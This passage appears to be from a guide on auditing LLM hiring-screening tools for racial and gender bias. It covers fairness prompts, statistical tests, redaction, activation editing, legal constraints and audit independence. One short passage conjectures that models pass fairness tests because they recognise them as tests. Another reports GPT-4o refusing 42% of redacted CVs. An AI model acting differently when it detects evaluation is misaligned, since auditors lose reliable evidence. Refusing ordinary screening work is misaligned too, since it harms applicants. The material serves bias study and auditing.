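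The fairness instructions also probably did not create the preference for Black and female applicants. Gao and colleagues found the same preference in most models released since 2024 without any such instruction, and Wang and colleagues found that post-training increases it. Results from Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that an instruction could still strengthen an existing preference.

The remaining explanations are conjecture. A short instruction may lose influence in a long prompt. Its position may also matter. Tamkin and colleagues put theirs after the description of the person, whereas Karvonen and Marks put theirs before the company text and the CV. An employer can easily test the effect of position by moving the instruction to the end, and the effect of length by replacing the company text with unrelated text of the same length.

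Another possibility is that the model can't follow the instruction because it can't tell what influences its decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks found signs that information about race and gender affected the models' internal processing even when the written reasoning didn't mention it. They had too few models to draw a firm conclusion, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. If this explanation is right, better wording won't help much, and removing the race and gender information or editing the model's activations would be more promising.

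A third conjecture is that a fairness instruction next to a bare CV looks like a test, while company details make the same task look like real work. The models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* could often identify fairness tests when asked. When shown one application at a time, they classified between 10% (Sonnet 5) and 96% (Gemini) as fairness tests. But nobody has shown that this recognition explains the results of Karvonen and Marks.

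### Comparing results with and without the instruction

Since no fairness instruction works for every model, the insurer has to test its own. It should run the same applications through the full production prompt with and without the instruction. In its earlier paired test of 400 applications, names typical of group X raised the acceptance rate by 5.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.8. If, with the instruction, 30 applications advance only with a group X name and 22 only with a group Y name, the measured gap is (30 − 22) ÷ 400 = 2.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.5.

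The instruction may have done nothing, even though the first gap was significant and the second is not. The change is only 3.0 points, and its margin of error is √(3.8² + 3.5²), or about 5.2 points, if the two runs are treated as independent. With the same rates, the insurer would need about 1,200 applications before a change of this size exceeded its margin of error. Showing that an instruction reduces a bias can take several times as much data as finding the bias.

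## Telling a removed disparity from a hidden one

Even if the insurer repeats its test with enough applications to be sure that the fairness instruction narrowed the gap between names, the tool may still treat the groups differently in ways the test doesn't cover, or it may have become worse at judging applications.

A correction has removed a disparity if the disparity does not reappear in tests with new applications, other signals of group membership and other measures, and the tool can still distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. The correction has hidden the disparity if it disappears only in the test the employer used to adjust the prompt. An auditor can apply both definitions without knowing what happens inside the model, because they refer only to results.

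### When the gap closes because the tool stops choosing

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested fairness instructions on two small open models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Each hiring prompt named one of 40 roles and gave the applicant's name, years of experience, degree and number of referrals. The name signalled that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white. The model answered yes or no.

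To calculate their bias score, the researchers compared the four decisions for each set of qualifications, one for each race, counting a yes as 1 and a no as 0. They took the standard deviation σ of those four numbers, averaged it over all N sets and multiplied by 100:

bias score = 100 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N) ÷ N

σ is 0 if all four decisions agree, 0.43 if one differs from the other three, and 0.5 if they split evenly, so the highest possible score is 50. Gemma scored 8.55 without an instruction, which means the name changed the outcome for between 17% and 20% of the sets.

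| Model | Instruction added to the prompt | Bias score | Applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 8.55 | 64% |
| Gemma | "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" | 20.34 | 44% |
| Gemma | The same, adding that it is "illegal and unethical" | 20.63 | 28% |
| Gemma | It is "very important" that demographic traits do not influence the decision | 0 | 0% |
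| LLaMA | None | 26.79 | 69% |
| LLaMA | "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" | 1.79 | 99% |

The plain instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias score. Under the "very important" instruction, Gemma rejected everyone. Under the plain one, LLaMA accepted 99 of every 100 applicants, although their experience ranged from none to 20 years. In an audit that reported only the bias score, Gemma's result would look like a complete success and LLaMA's like a near-complete one. Impact ratios would at least produce a spreadsheet error for Gemma, because they would be 0 ÷ 0, but LLaMA's would all be close to 1.

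Like the flip rate in the call-centre study, the bias score doesn't separate consistent racial bias from arbitrary reactions to individual names. The models are also far smaller than those in most commercial tools, and Nguyen and Tan chose prompts under which the models showed bias. When Tamkin and colleagues added a similar appeal to importance to Claude 2.0's prompts, the model still largely separated strong cases from weak ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an audit has to measure than of how often instructions stop a tool from making that distinction.

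Milder cases are easier to miss. For example, GPT-4o's racial gap narrowed mainly because reasoning made the model more lenient. If an instruction raised the insurer's acceptance rates from 55% and 50% to 95% and 94%, the gap would fall from 5 points to 1, but the gap in log-odds would fall only from 0.20 to 0.19.

A model can also lower its bias score by declining to answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, used BBQ, which contains both answerable questions and questions whose correct answer is "Unknown". Adding a short phrase meant to draw on the model's knowledge of bias lowered Mistral-7B's bias score on the unanswerable questions from 3.00 to 0.15. On the answerable questions, correct answers fell from 77% to 17% and "Unknown" answers rose from 13% to 77%.

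The bias score for the answers it still gave to those questions fell only from 4.69 to 3.10. Yang and colleagues call such progress "false prosperity". Their models date from 2022 and 2023, but a score that leaves out "Unknown" answers could mislead an auditor about a newer model too. In a workplace, the equivalent would be a screening tool that starts to answer "insufficient information" for most applicants.

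### Biases that carry over into prompted use

A prompt may also leave a model's pattern of bias intact. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar and colleagues tested this with sentences that mention two occupations. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients, and the model had to choose which of the two the pronoun meant. They measured bias for each of 40 occupations as the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she".

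The researchers measured these biases from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation, without a multiple-choice prompt. They then repeated the measurement with one. The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. The table shows the results of adding prompts against bias to Llama 3 8B.

| Prompt | Average size of the bias | Correlation with the underlying biases |
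|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction against bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer, then reconsider | 29.6% | 0.97 |
| Reason with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Opening statement that most people in each job are of the less stereotypical sex | 9.3% | −0.47 |
| The same, but "all" instead of "most" | 18.1% | −0.62 |

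The placeholders worked well on this model, but on the other three the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. The opening statements made the correlations negative, meaning the model now tended to lean the opposite way, so they partly replaced one bias with another. The "all" version also reduced accuracy from 98% to 80% on sentences that fitted the stereotype. Neutral openings such as "all people are alive" left the average bias at about 29%, so the extra words alone didn't cause these changes. Across models, tasks and groups, no prompting method consistently stopped the biases from carrying over.

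As in the comparison of base and post-trained models, the correlation can stay high even if the biases change size, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a prompt failed. Stronger evidence of failure is that the more ordinary prompts barely changed the size of the bias in Llama 3 8B. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, and working out whom a pronoun refers to is very different from choosing whom to interview. But an auditor can use the pattern to decide which jobs to retest first.

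### Models that pass direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, which seemed to have little bias. On BBQ questions without enough evidence to answer, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted a psychological test of associations, giving the model a list of words about home and work and asking it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each one.

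association score = share of home words given to Julia + share of work words given to Ben − 1

If Julia gets 3 of 7 home words and Ben gets 6 of 7 work words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. When GPT-4 had to sort words between "white" and "black", one response gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

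The researchers also had each model write short profiles of two people and then assign each person a role, such as leading a workshop on weddings or one on management. These decisions followed stereotypes too, though less strongly than the word associations. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The bias was smaller when the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. An employer that tested its prompt changes on single CVs could therefore find no bias, even though the tool was still biased when a recruiter asked it to compare two people.

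Reasoning before answering lowers the association score in some models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes with reasoning on and off. The average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181 for Claude Opus 4.1. It was also lower for OpenAI's o3 (0.130) than for GPT-4.1 (0.413), but those two models may differ in more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant change.

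Apsel and Jones then tested words with no link to social groups. "Cause", for example, is neutral in itself but often appears beside negative words such as "damage", while "restore" tends to appear beside more positive ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. Reasoning seems to affect stereotypes in particular, perhaps because developers train models to avoid them. The researchers leave open whether the reasoning models are less biased or only score lower on this task. To find out, an auditor would have to check whether reasoning also closes the gap in decisions.

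### Do associations matter if decisions stay the same?

An employer may care about a model's word associations only if they affect decisions, such as whether Julia gets an interview. Bai and colleagues found that in GPT-4, each one-unit increase in the association score went with 2.68 times the odds of a stereotyped decision, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word pairs may have influenced the decision that followed. The decisions also closely mirrored the word test, as the researchers acknowledge.

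*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) applied the same kind of decision test to medicine. About 66% of valid decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group, compared with the 50% expected without bias. This shows that stereotypes can influence a model's choices when it has to give a good label to one person and a bad one to another. Most screening tools, however, can advance both candidates or neither.

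The best evidence for the objection comes from *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), which tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some common and some typical of the country's elite. When the models had to divide 100 points between universities or schools of different status, seven of the eight gave significantly more points to the high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones. The models then scored invented applicants for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the names changed.

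Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, a difference of 62 points, but its decision scores for elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points. In five models, any effect on decisions was too small to matter by a standard Abdullah X set in advance. Across the eight models, the strength of the association barely predicted the effect on decisions (r = 0.20, p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the main task gave explicit weights for each qualification, which left little room for a surname to affect decisions. Removing those weights still produced no significant elite advantage after correction for multiple tests.

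Bias tests may not predict each other's results, even when they are closer to ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared short artificial tests of gender bias with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of typical product users, and exercises for people learning English. Of seven models, the one that was least biased on the artificial tests was the least biased in the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. Results from the three writing tasks were also largely uncorrelated with each other.

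In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2024) argues that researchers will always be able to find prompts that bring out a bias, because further training changes a model's response to certain kinds of input without guaranteeing how it will respond to others. Jessica therefore suggests asking how likely a task is to occur in real use. By that standard, ranking CVs matters much more than assigning words to the names Julia and Ben.

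For screening tools, the objection is largely right. A biased association score is a reason to test decisions, particularly comparisons, but it doesn't show that the tool discriminates, and a low score doesn't rule out discrimination. For writing tools, the objection is weaker because the association can appear in the text they produce, such as a performance review.

### A protocol for checking a correction

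Before changing the prompt, the insurer should decide the largest gap it will accept. Abdullah X used a margin of 0.10 standard deviations and two one-sided tests, one to check that the effect was not above +0.10 and the other that it was not below −0.10. With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, the insurer's tool passes if the 90% range around the measured gap lies entirely between −2 and +2. The range is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error on one side.

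In the insurer's test with the instruction, changing the name changed 13% of decisions. At that rate, the insurer would need at least about 880 applications to pass, even if the measured gap were exactly zero. If the true gap were zero, it would need about 2,800 for a four-in-five chance of passing. It would need far fewer with a margin of 5 points, but the original gap was 5 points, so passing would be weak evidence that the disparity was gone. Two of Abdullah X's models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, had no significant gap between elite and common surnames but still failed the stricter test because their ranges were too wide.

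The insurer should write and compare its instructions on one set of applications and run the final test on another, with new names and different job advertisements. Otherwise, chance will make the best-scoring instruction look more effective than it is. Suppose the insurer tries five instructions and none of them changes the 5-point gap. If each is tested on 400 applications and the errors are independent, the best of the five would show a gap of about 2.7 points on average. On new applications, its gap would return to about 5 points.

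The results need to include acceptance rates and accuracy as well as the gap. To measure accuracy, the insurer could ask experienced recruiters to sort applications, with the names removed, into strong and weak. The table shows four possible results on a new set of applications with equal numbers of strong and weak ones.

| Result | Advanced with X names | Advanced with Y names | Strong applications advanced | Weak applications advanced |
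|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 55% | 50% | 85% | 20% |
| Instruction 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction 2 | 95% | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Instruction 3 | 52% | 52% | 54% | 50% |
| Instruction 4 | 52% | 52% | 85% | 19% |

All four instructions bring the gap to 1 point or less. Instruction 3 keeps the acceptance rate about the same, but the decisions made under it are close to random. Only Instruction 4 closes the gap without making the tool worse at judging applicants. If the tool gives scores, the insurer should check both the scores and the order in which they rank the applicants. In Abdullah X's study, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were off by an average of 58 points but still ranked the applicants roughly in line with their qualifications.

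Next, the insurer should submit the same applications with the names removed, as a baseline. If the original tool advances 54% of them, compared with 55% for X names and 50% for Y names, it is mainly penalising Y names. After a successful correction, the rates for both kinds of name should be close to the rate without names. The baseline can also reveal effects that comparing names would miss. For example, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower with any surname, whether elite, common or rare, than with none.

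A tool that has stopped reacting to names may still react to pronouns, a women's college or membership of an ethnic professional association, so the insurer should repeat the test with each of these. It should also assess candidates singly and in pairs, reverse the question, and use the full production prompt, including the kind of company details that exposed gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. The layout of an application can also matter. When Nguyen and Tan edited a model's internal activations, a correction developed on profiles written as sentences failed on profiles written as bulleted lists.

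The disparity counts as removed if the gap stays within the margin for every signal and setting tested, on applications not used to write the prompt, and the tool separates strong from weak candidates about as well as before. If the gap is within the margin on the first set but clearly outside it in any later test, the instruction has hidden the disparity. If a range crosses the margin, the insurer can't yet tell and needs to test more applications.

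The insurer can also check live decisions, though this takes longer. If the instruction stops the tool from responding to names, the impact ratio for claims handlers should rise from 0.75 to about 0.82, although changes in who applies will also affect the ratio. The insurer has to repeat these checks, like any other test of the tool, after every update.

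## Removing information or editing the model instead of instructing it

A fairness instruction leaves the applicant's name in the prompt, where it can still affect the decision. If the instruction fails the insurer's checks, the company can remove the name, edit the model so that the name no longer affects its output, or give the tool less say over who gets an interview. Removing the name requires only control of the input, but editing the model requires access to its weights.

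### Redacting names

Redaction means removing names or other identifying details before the model sees the input. Hoffstedde and colleagues compared it with a fairness instruction in a Japanese setting. They took 60 anonymised American CVs from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. Five models then scored each CV from 1 to 10 for two jobs, under 12 male and 12 female names. The researchers repeated this with the name visible, with the name visible and a fairness instruction added, and with the name redacted, for a total of 43,200 queries.

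With names visible and no instruction, women scored 0.162 points higher than men with the same CV. Telling the models to disregard names and gender completely, and not to infer one from the other, changed the gap by an estimated −0.023 points, with a 95% range from −0.068 to +0.021. The instruction may therefore have had no effect, or it may have cut the gap by up to about 40%. The researchers tried only one wording. The advantage for women shrank somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

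For the redacted version, a program that detects personal details replaced every name with the same placeholder. In the four models the researchers could analyse, women had an advantage of 0.139 points when names were included, and redaction cut it by 0.135 points.

The design guaranteed a result like this, because the "male" and "female" versions of each CV were identical without the name, so no model could favour either. The experiment showed that the program found every name and that redaction barely changed the average score. It also showed that the scores were noisy, since 17% of the identical pairs received different scores even at a temperature of zero. But it can't show how well redaction works on real applications, where men's and women's differ in more than the name.

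The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to the model's content safety filter. If an employer's software treated a refusal as a rejection, it would reject 420 of every 1,000 applicants because of the placeholder. The insurer could try a plainer label such as "Candidate 17", though the study did not test one. It should also count refusals separately for each group.

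Even perfect redaction of names would remove only about 5 points of the insurer's 15-point gap between the groups. Some of the rest may reflect differences in qualifications, and some may come from other details that reveal a person's group.

### What a redacted CV still reveals

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) studied such details in Singapore. The researchers had an LLM write one nameless CV for each of 100 real job advertisements. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One CV might mention speaking Malay and working at a mosque, while another might mention speaking Mandarin and building custom computers. Five versions of each CV per group made 4,000 CVs, in addition to the 100 originals.

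The researchers asked models to identify each candidate's ethnicity and gender. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores, which combine how many of its guesses were right with how many members of each group it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Details left in the CV | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for gender |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
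| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The model could infer candidates' ethnicity from languages alone, but it inferred gender from several weaker clues together. If only the hobbies were removed, it would still identify most candidates' gender correctly. Human volunteers who saw all four details did about as well as the model.

The details also affected how 18 LLMs judged the candidates. In one test, each model scored every CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers calculated how often each group reached the top score for a job. If the added details made no difference, all the CVs for a job would tie and every group would reach the top score every time. On average, groups reached it about 30% of the time, and the best and worst groups in each model were typically 6 percentage points apart.

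Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight groups, but the models largely agreed on the order. Chinese men most often came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, which is not what most tests that change only names have found. Asking for a short explanation before the score widened the average gap slightly, but the effect varied by model.

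Some of the details may reflect ability, as a robotics club might for an engineering job. Tan and colleagues therefore also compared CVs that differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that did not require a particular language. The version typical of Chinese candidates won most often in all four models they tested. Relevant hobbies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though Mandarin could still be useful to a business in Singapore. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, and they warn that the results do not estimate real rates of discrimination. The study is better evidence that models can identify groups in redacted CVs than of how much real applicants are disadvantaged.

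Mentioning a college on a CV can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymised CVs saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's company details in the prompt, the open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 percentage points. The researchers matched the colleges roughly by region and standing, but the models may have reacted to something other than race, such as sex, because Morehouse is a men's college.

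Besides the name, the insurer could delete hobbies and graduation dates, and replace "BA in economics, Howard University" with "BA in economics". Each deletion may also remove useful information, such as experience as treasurer of a charity. The auditor can repeat the search for proxies on the redacted applications to see what remains, although an LLM may detect clues that a simpler model misses.

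### Editing the model's activations

Internal editing changes the model's activations while it runs, without altering the application, so that a trait such as race no longer affects the output. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. Each layer of the model produces thousands of them for every word or part of a word, and together they specify a point in a space with that many dimensions. Earlier research had found that models often represent a trait as a direction in this space. Activations for text about one group tend to lie further along that direction than activations for text about the other.

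To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks used the short invented descriptions that Tamkin and colleagues had published. At each layer, they calculated the average activation r₁ for descriptions of one race and r₂ for the other. Let s be the standard deviation of each number in the activations, and |d| the length of d:

d = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ (s + 0.0001)

u = d ÷ |d|

Dividing by s stops the numbers that vary most from dominating the result, and the 0.0001 prevents division by zero. The direction u has a length of 1. To find how far an activation v lies along it, one multiplies each number in v by the matching number in u and adds up the results, written v · u. The midpoint b between the two groups, and the edited activation v′, are then:

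b = (r₁ · u + r₂ · u) ÷ 2

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is (4, 6) and r₂ is (1, 2), their difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction, r₁ and r₂ lie at 7.2 and 2.2, and their midpoint is 4.7. A new applicant's activation of (5, 5) lies at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so the edit moves it back by 2.3, to about (3.6, 3.2). The edit moves every other applicant's activation to 4.7 along this direction too, and leaves its position at right angles to the direction unchanged.

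Karvonen and Marks set the position to the midpoint for race and gender together, at every layer and every word. They had first tried setting it to zero, which worked on Mistral and Gemma-2 but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the midpoint method, the gaps by race and sex in all four open models fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. With Meta's details and no editing, the racial gap had reached 11.6 points. The edit also worked on the CVs with college affiliations, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. They regard this as their best evidence that the models were reacting to race. Every prompt still contained a fairness instruction, so the results show the combined effect of the edit and the instruction.

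The next table shows two possible side effects. The knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Knowledge test, before | Knowledge test, after | Accepted with Meta details, before | Accepted with Meta details, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
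| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The losses on the knowledge test ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Its racial gap was 10.3 points, so raising white applicants to the rate of Black applicants would have added only about 5 points to the average, and closing a gap of the same size between men and women would have added about another 5.

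The model also became more lenient, but this doesn't explain the smaller gap, because at an acceptance rate of 67% the original racial difference in log-odds would still have produced a gap of about 9 points. The study did not measure whether the edited models could still tell strong applicants from weak ones, and a general knowledge test can't show that.

### Why another editing method worked less well

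Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different edit on two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They looked for a larger part of the activation that carries information about race, covering 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. To find it, they copied part of one applicant's activation into another's and searched for the part that changed the decision the way swapping the names would. They then replaced that part with its average across applicants.

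Averaging the race part reduced Gemma's bias score by 37% in hiring (from 8.55 to 5.31) and by 57% in a similar test of university admissions (from 13.54 to 5.75). For LLaMA, it reduced the score by 32% in admissions but did not work in hiring. Removing the race part entirely made Gemma reject every job applicant.

These percentages understate how well the method worked compared with Karvonen and Marks's, because the two studies measured bias differently. Nguyen and Tan's score also counts arbitrary differences in how the model treats individual names, which largely cancel out in a group's acceptance rate. The largest gap between any two races in Gemma's acceptance rates fell from 7.5 percentage points to 1.5 in hiring and from 12.3 to 5.3 in admissions, where white applicants went from the highest rate to the lowest.

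More seriously, the edit transferred poorly to other prompts. When the researchers changed the admissions profiles from sentences to bulleted lists, an edit developed on the sentences cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. An edit developed for admissions lowered the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing 500 random dimensions also lowered it, to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.

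Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred from short descriptions to full CVs. They used larger models than Nguyen and Tan and edited every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited one layer at the last word of the prompt. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered, so an employer should test an edit on every application format it receives.

Only someone who can change a model's calculations while it runs can edit it internally. An employer or vendor that runs an open model such as Gemma or Mistral on its own computers can do this with some specialist help. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot, although its developer could. An employer that buys a finished screening product can ask whether the vendor has edited the model and request the test results. Both studies covered few traits, so a vendor would need suitable examples and new tests to do the same for age or disability.

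### Changing the criteria or the model

Instead of asking for an overall judgement, the insurer could also have the model check for specific requirements, such as two years of experience with claims, and combine the answers by a fixed formula. This leaves less room for a name to influence the result, but there is little evidence on how much it helps. The requirements can also cause a disparity, as the forklift licence did.

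Switching to another model or set of criteria may reduce a disparity without making the tool less accurate. Lawyers call the replacement a less discriminatory alternative if it serves the employer's purpose equally well and has less disparate impact. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists for predictive models, because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

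Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and half of each group are suitable. The insurer compares two models.

| | Model 1, group X | Model 1, group Y | Model 2, group X | Model 2, group Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants advanced, of 50 | 45 | 35 | 41 | 39 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced, of 50 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

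Both models correctly assess 80% of applicants in each group, but the impact ratio is 0.67 for Model 1 and 0.92 for Model 2. How far a disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy depends on how many mistakes the original model makes. The strict forklift tool made none, so any tool with a smaller disparity would have been less accurate.

Developers already try many versions of a model, with different inputs and settings, to find the most accurate one. Black and colleagues suggest also comparing the versions on disparity and choosing the least discriminatory among those with about the same accuracy. Their main practical example is the lender Upstart, where an independent monitor found models with comparable performance and less disparate impact. Employers would find it harder to show that two models are equally accurate, because they seldom learn how rejected applicants would have performed,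 while a lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. As with prompts, the insurer should test the model it chooses on new applications.

### Who has to look for an alternative

Black and colleagues argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models, because they have the data and software that a rejected applicant lacks. They read US case law to mean that an alternative need not always be exactly as effective as the original, and may cost somewhat more. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that various federal and state regulators had told firms to search for alternatives while developing algorithms.

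The Office of Legal Counsel reads the law much more strictly in its 2026 opinion. Under this reading, the person complaining must prove that the alternative would be equally effective, given its cost and other burdens. If the cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, that person loses on this point.

The opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, choosing Model 2 because of its impact ratio could be risky, although Black and colleagues think the law should require such a choice. Changes the insurer can justify by the job alone, such as dropping a requirement that doesn't predict performance, are easier to defend under either view.

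The opinion states the position of the executive branch. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the third step, at which an applicant can propose an alternative, is part of Title VII and that an agency cannot repeal it. State law can be more demanding. According to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*, California rules in force since October 2025 require employers to show that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same objective. An employer that hires in California has good reason to record the alternatives it tested.

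### Changing scores and cut-offs

The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to adjust the scores, but US law forbids adjusting them by group. Congress added the ban to Title VII in 1991, partly to end "race norming", in which testers scored people relative to others of their own race. The provision prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011).

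The insurer therefore can't add five points to the scores of one racial group, or require 65 points from women and 70 from men. The adjusted forklift tool, which added points to group B's scores, would be illegal if the groups were races or sexes. Even if a court decided that an LLM's score for a CV was not a "test", another provision of the same law generally forbids making race or sex a motivating factor in an employment practice.

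An employer can choose a different cut-off for everyone if it has a job-related reason. Suppose the insurer's tool advances 60% of group X and 45% of group Y at a cut-off of 70. Lowering the cut-off to 60 advances 80% of group X and 70% of group Y. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.88, and 300 of the 400 applicants go forward instead of 210. But the tool still ranks applicants in the same order, so if recruiters then interview only those with the highest scores, the disparity will return at the next stage.

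The insurer could instead keep the cut-off and stop rejecting people automatically. At a cut-off of 70, the tool rejects 80 applicants from group X and 110 from group Y. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each of those 190 applications would need about 16 hours. If the recruiter advanced a fifth of the rejected applicants in each group, the selection rates would rise to 68% and 56%, for a ratio of 0.82.

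The recruiter should not see the tool's scores, because participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely followed biased recommendations. Recruiters may have their own biases, so the insurer has to measure the result by group.

The table compares these corrections by the access they need, the evidence for them and their drawbacks.

| Correction | Access needed | Evidence | Side effects | Remaining risk |
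|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting names | The input | Removes the effect of the name by design | GPT-4o refused 42% of redacted requests | Languages, colleges and other proxies |
| Redacting further details | The input | In the study by Tan and colleagues, a model identified groups less well with fewer details | Loss of relevant qualifications | Proxies that the employer overlooks |
| Internal editing | The model's weights and the means to run it | Gaps below 2.5 points in four open models; weaker results in two small ones | Loss of 0.1–3.7 points on a knowledge test; changes in acceptance rates | Other traits and application formats |
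| Another model or other criteria | A choice of models, or control of the criteria | Sound theory and an example from lending; little evidence from hiring | Cost of the search; legal dispute over choosing by racial impact | An apparent improvement that is due to chance |
| A lower cut-off for everyone | The tool's settings | The ratio usually rises as the tool becomes less selective | More applications to read | The disparity returns at the next stage |
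| No automatic rejection | The hiring process | Mixed results on whether reviewers correct bias | Staff time | Reviewers' own biases, or reliance on the score |

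## Who carries out the audit and who can check it

The insurer's own staff could run all the tests described so far. But an applicant who reads that the tool passed a bias audit needs to know who ran the audit, who decided what it would test, and whether anyone could hold back a bad result.

In an internal audit, the employer or vendor examines its own tool. In a commissioned audit, one of them pays an outside firm to do it. In an independent audit, someone with no financial tie to either, such as a university researcher or a regulator, decides what to examine.

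| | Internal | Commissioned | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the logs, the prompt, final decisions and any demographic data | Whatever the client supplies | Often only the product itself, unless a company or court grants more |
| Choice of question | Management | The client, or the law that requires the audit | The auditor, within the limits of access |
| Incentives | To prevent harm and lawsuits, but also to spare colleagues | To do credible work, but also to keep the client | To publish something notable, which can favour alarming results |
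| Publication | Rare | If the client agrees or the law demands it | Usual |

Some audits fall between these types. Bommasani and colleagues depended on pymetrics for their data, but pymetrics could not stop them from publishing their findings. Readers can learn more from the terms of such an agreement than from the word "independent".

### Advantages and risks of an internal audit

The main argument for an internal audit is that a company has better access to its own tool. Harvey and colleagues had to type 720 prompts into Amazon's app by hand, and they could not test the correction they suggested. Amazon could have run the prompts and tested the correction quickly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which even firms paid to audit hiring tools in New York described serious trouble getting the data they needed.

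An internal team can also act earlier than outsiders, who usually start after applicants have lost opportunities. The insurer could run last year's applications through a new tool and fix a gap before the tool rejects anyone.

The main weakness is that the people who decide what to test may prefer not to find bias. They can test for race and sex but not age, or check the tool's scores and ignore what recruiters do with them. They can also choose which results to report. Suppose the insurer's 200 applicants per group arrive evenly over four quarters, and the tool's true selection rates are 60% and 45%. In any one quarter, the impact ratio has a better than one-in-three chance of reaching the passing mark of 0.8 by luck. The chance of at least one pass in the year is roughly 85%, so an insurer that reports only its best quarter will probably report a pass.

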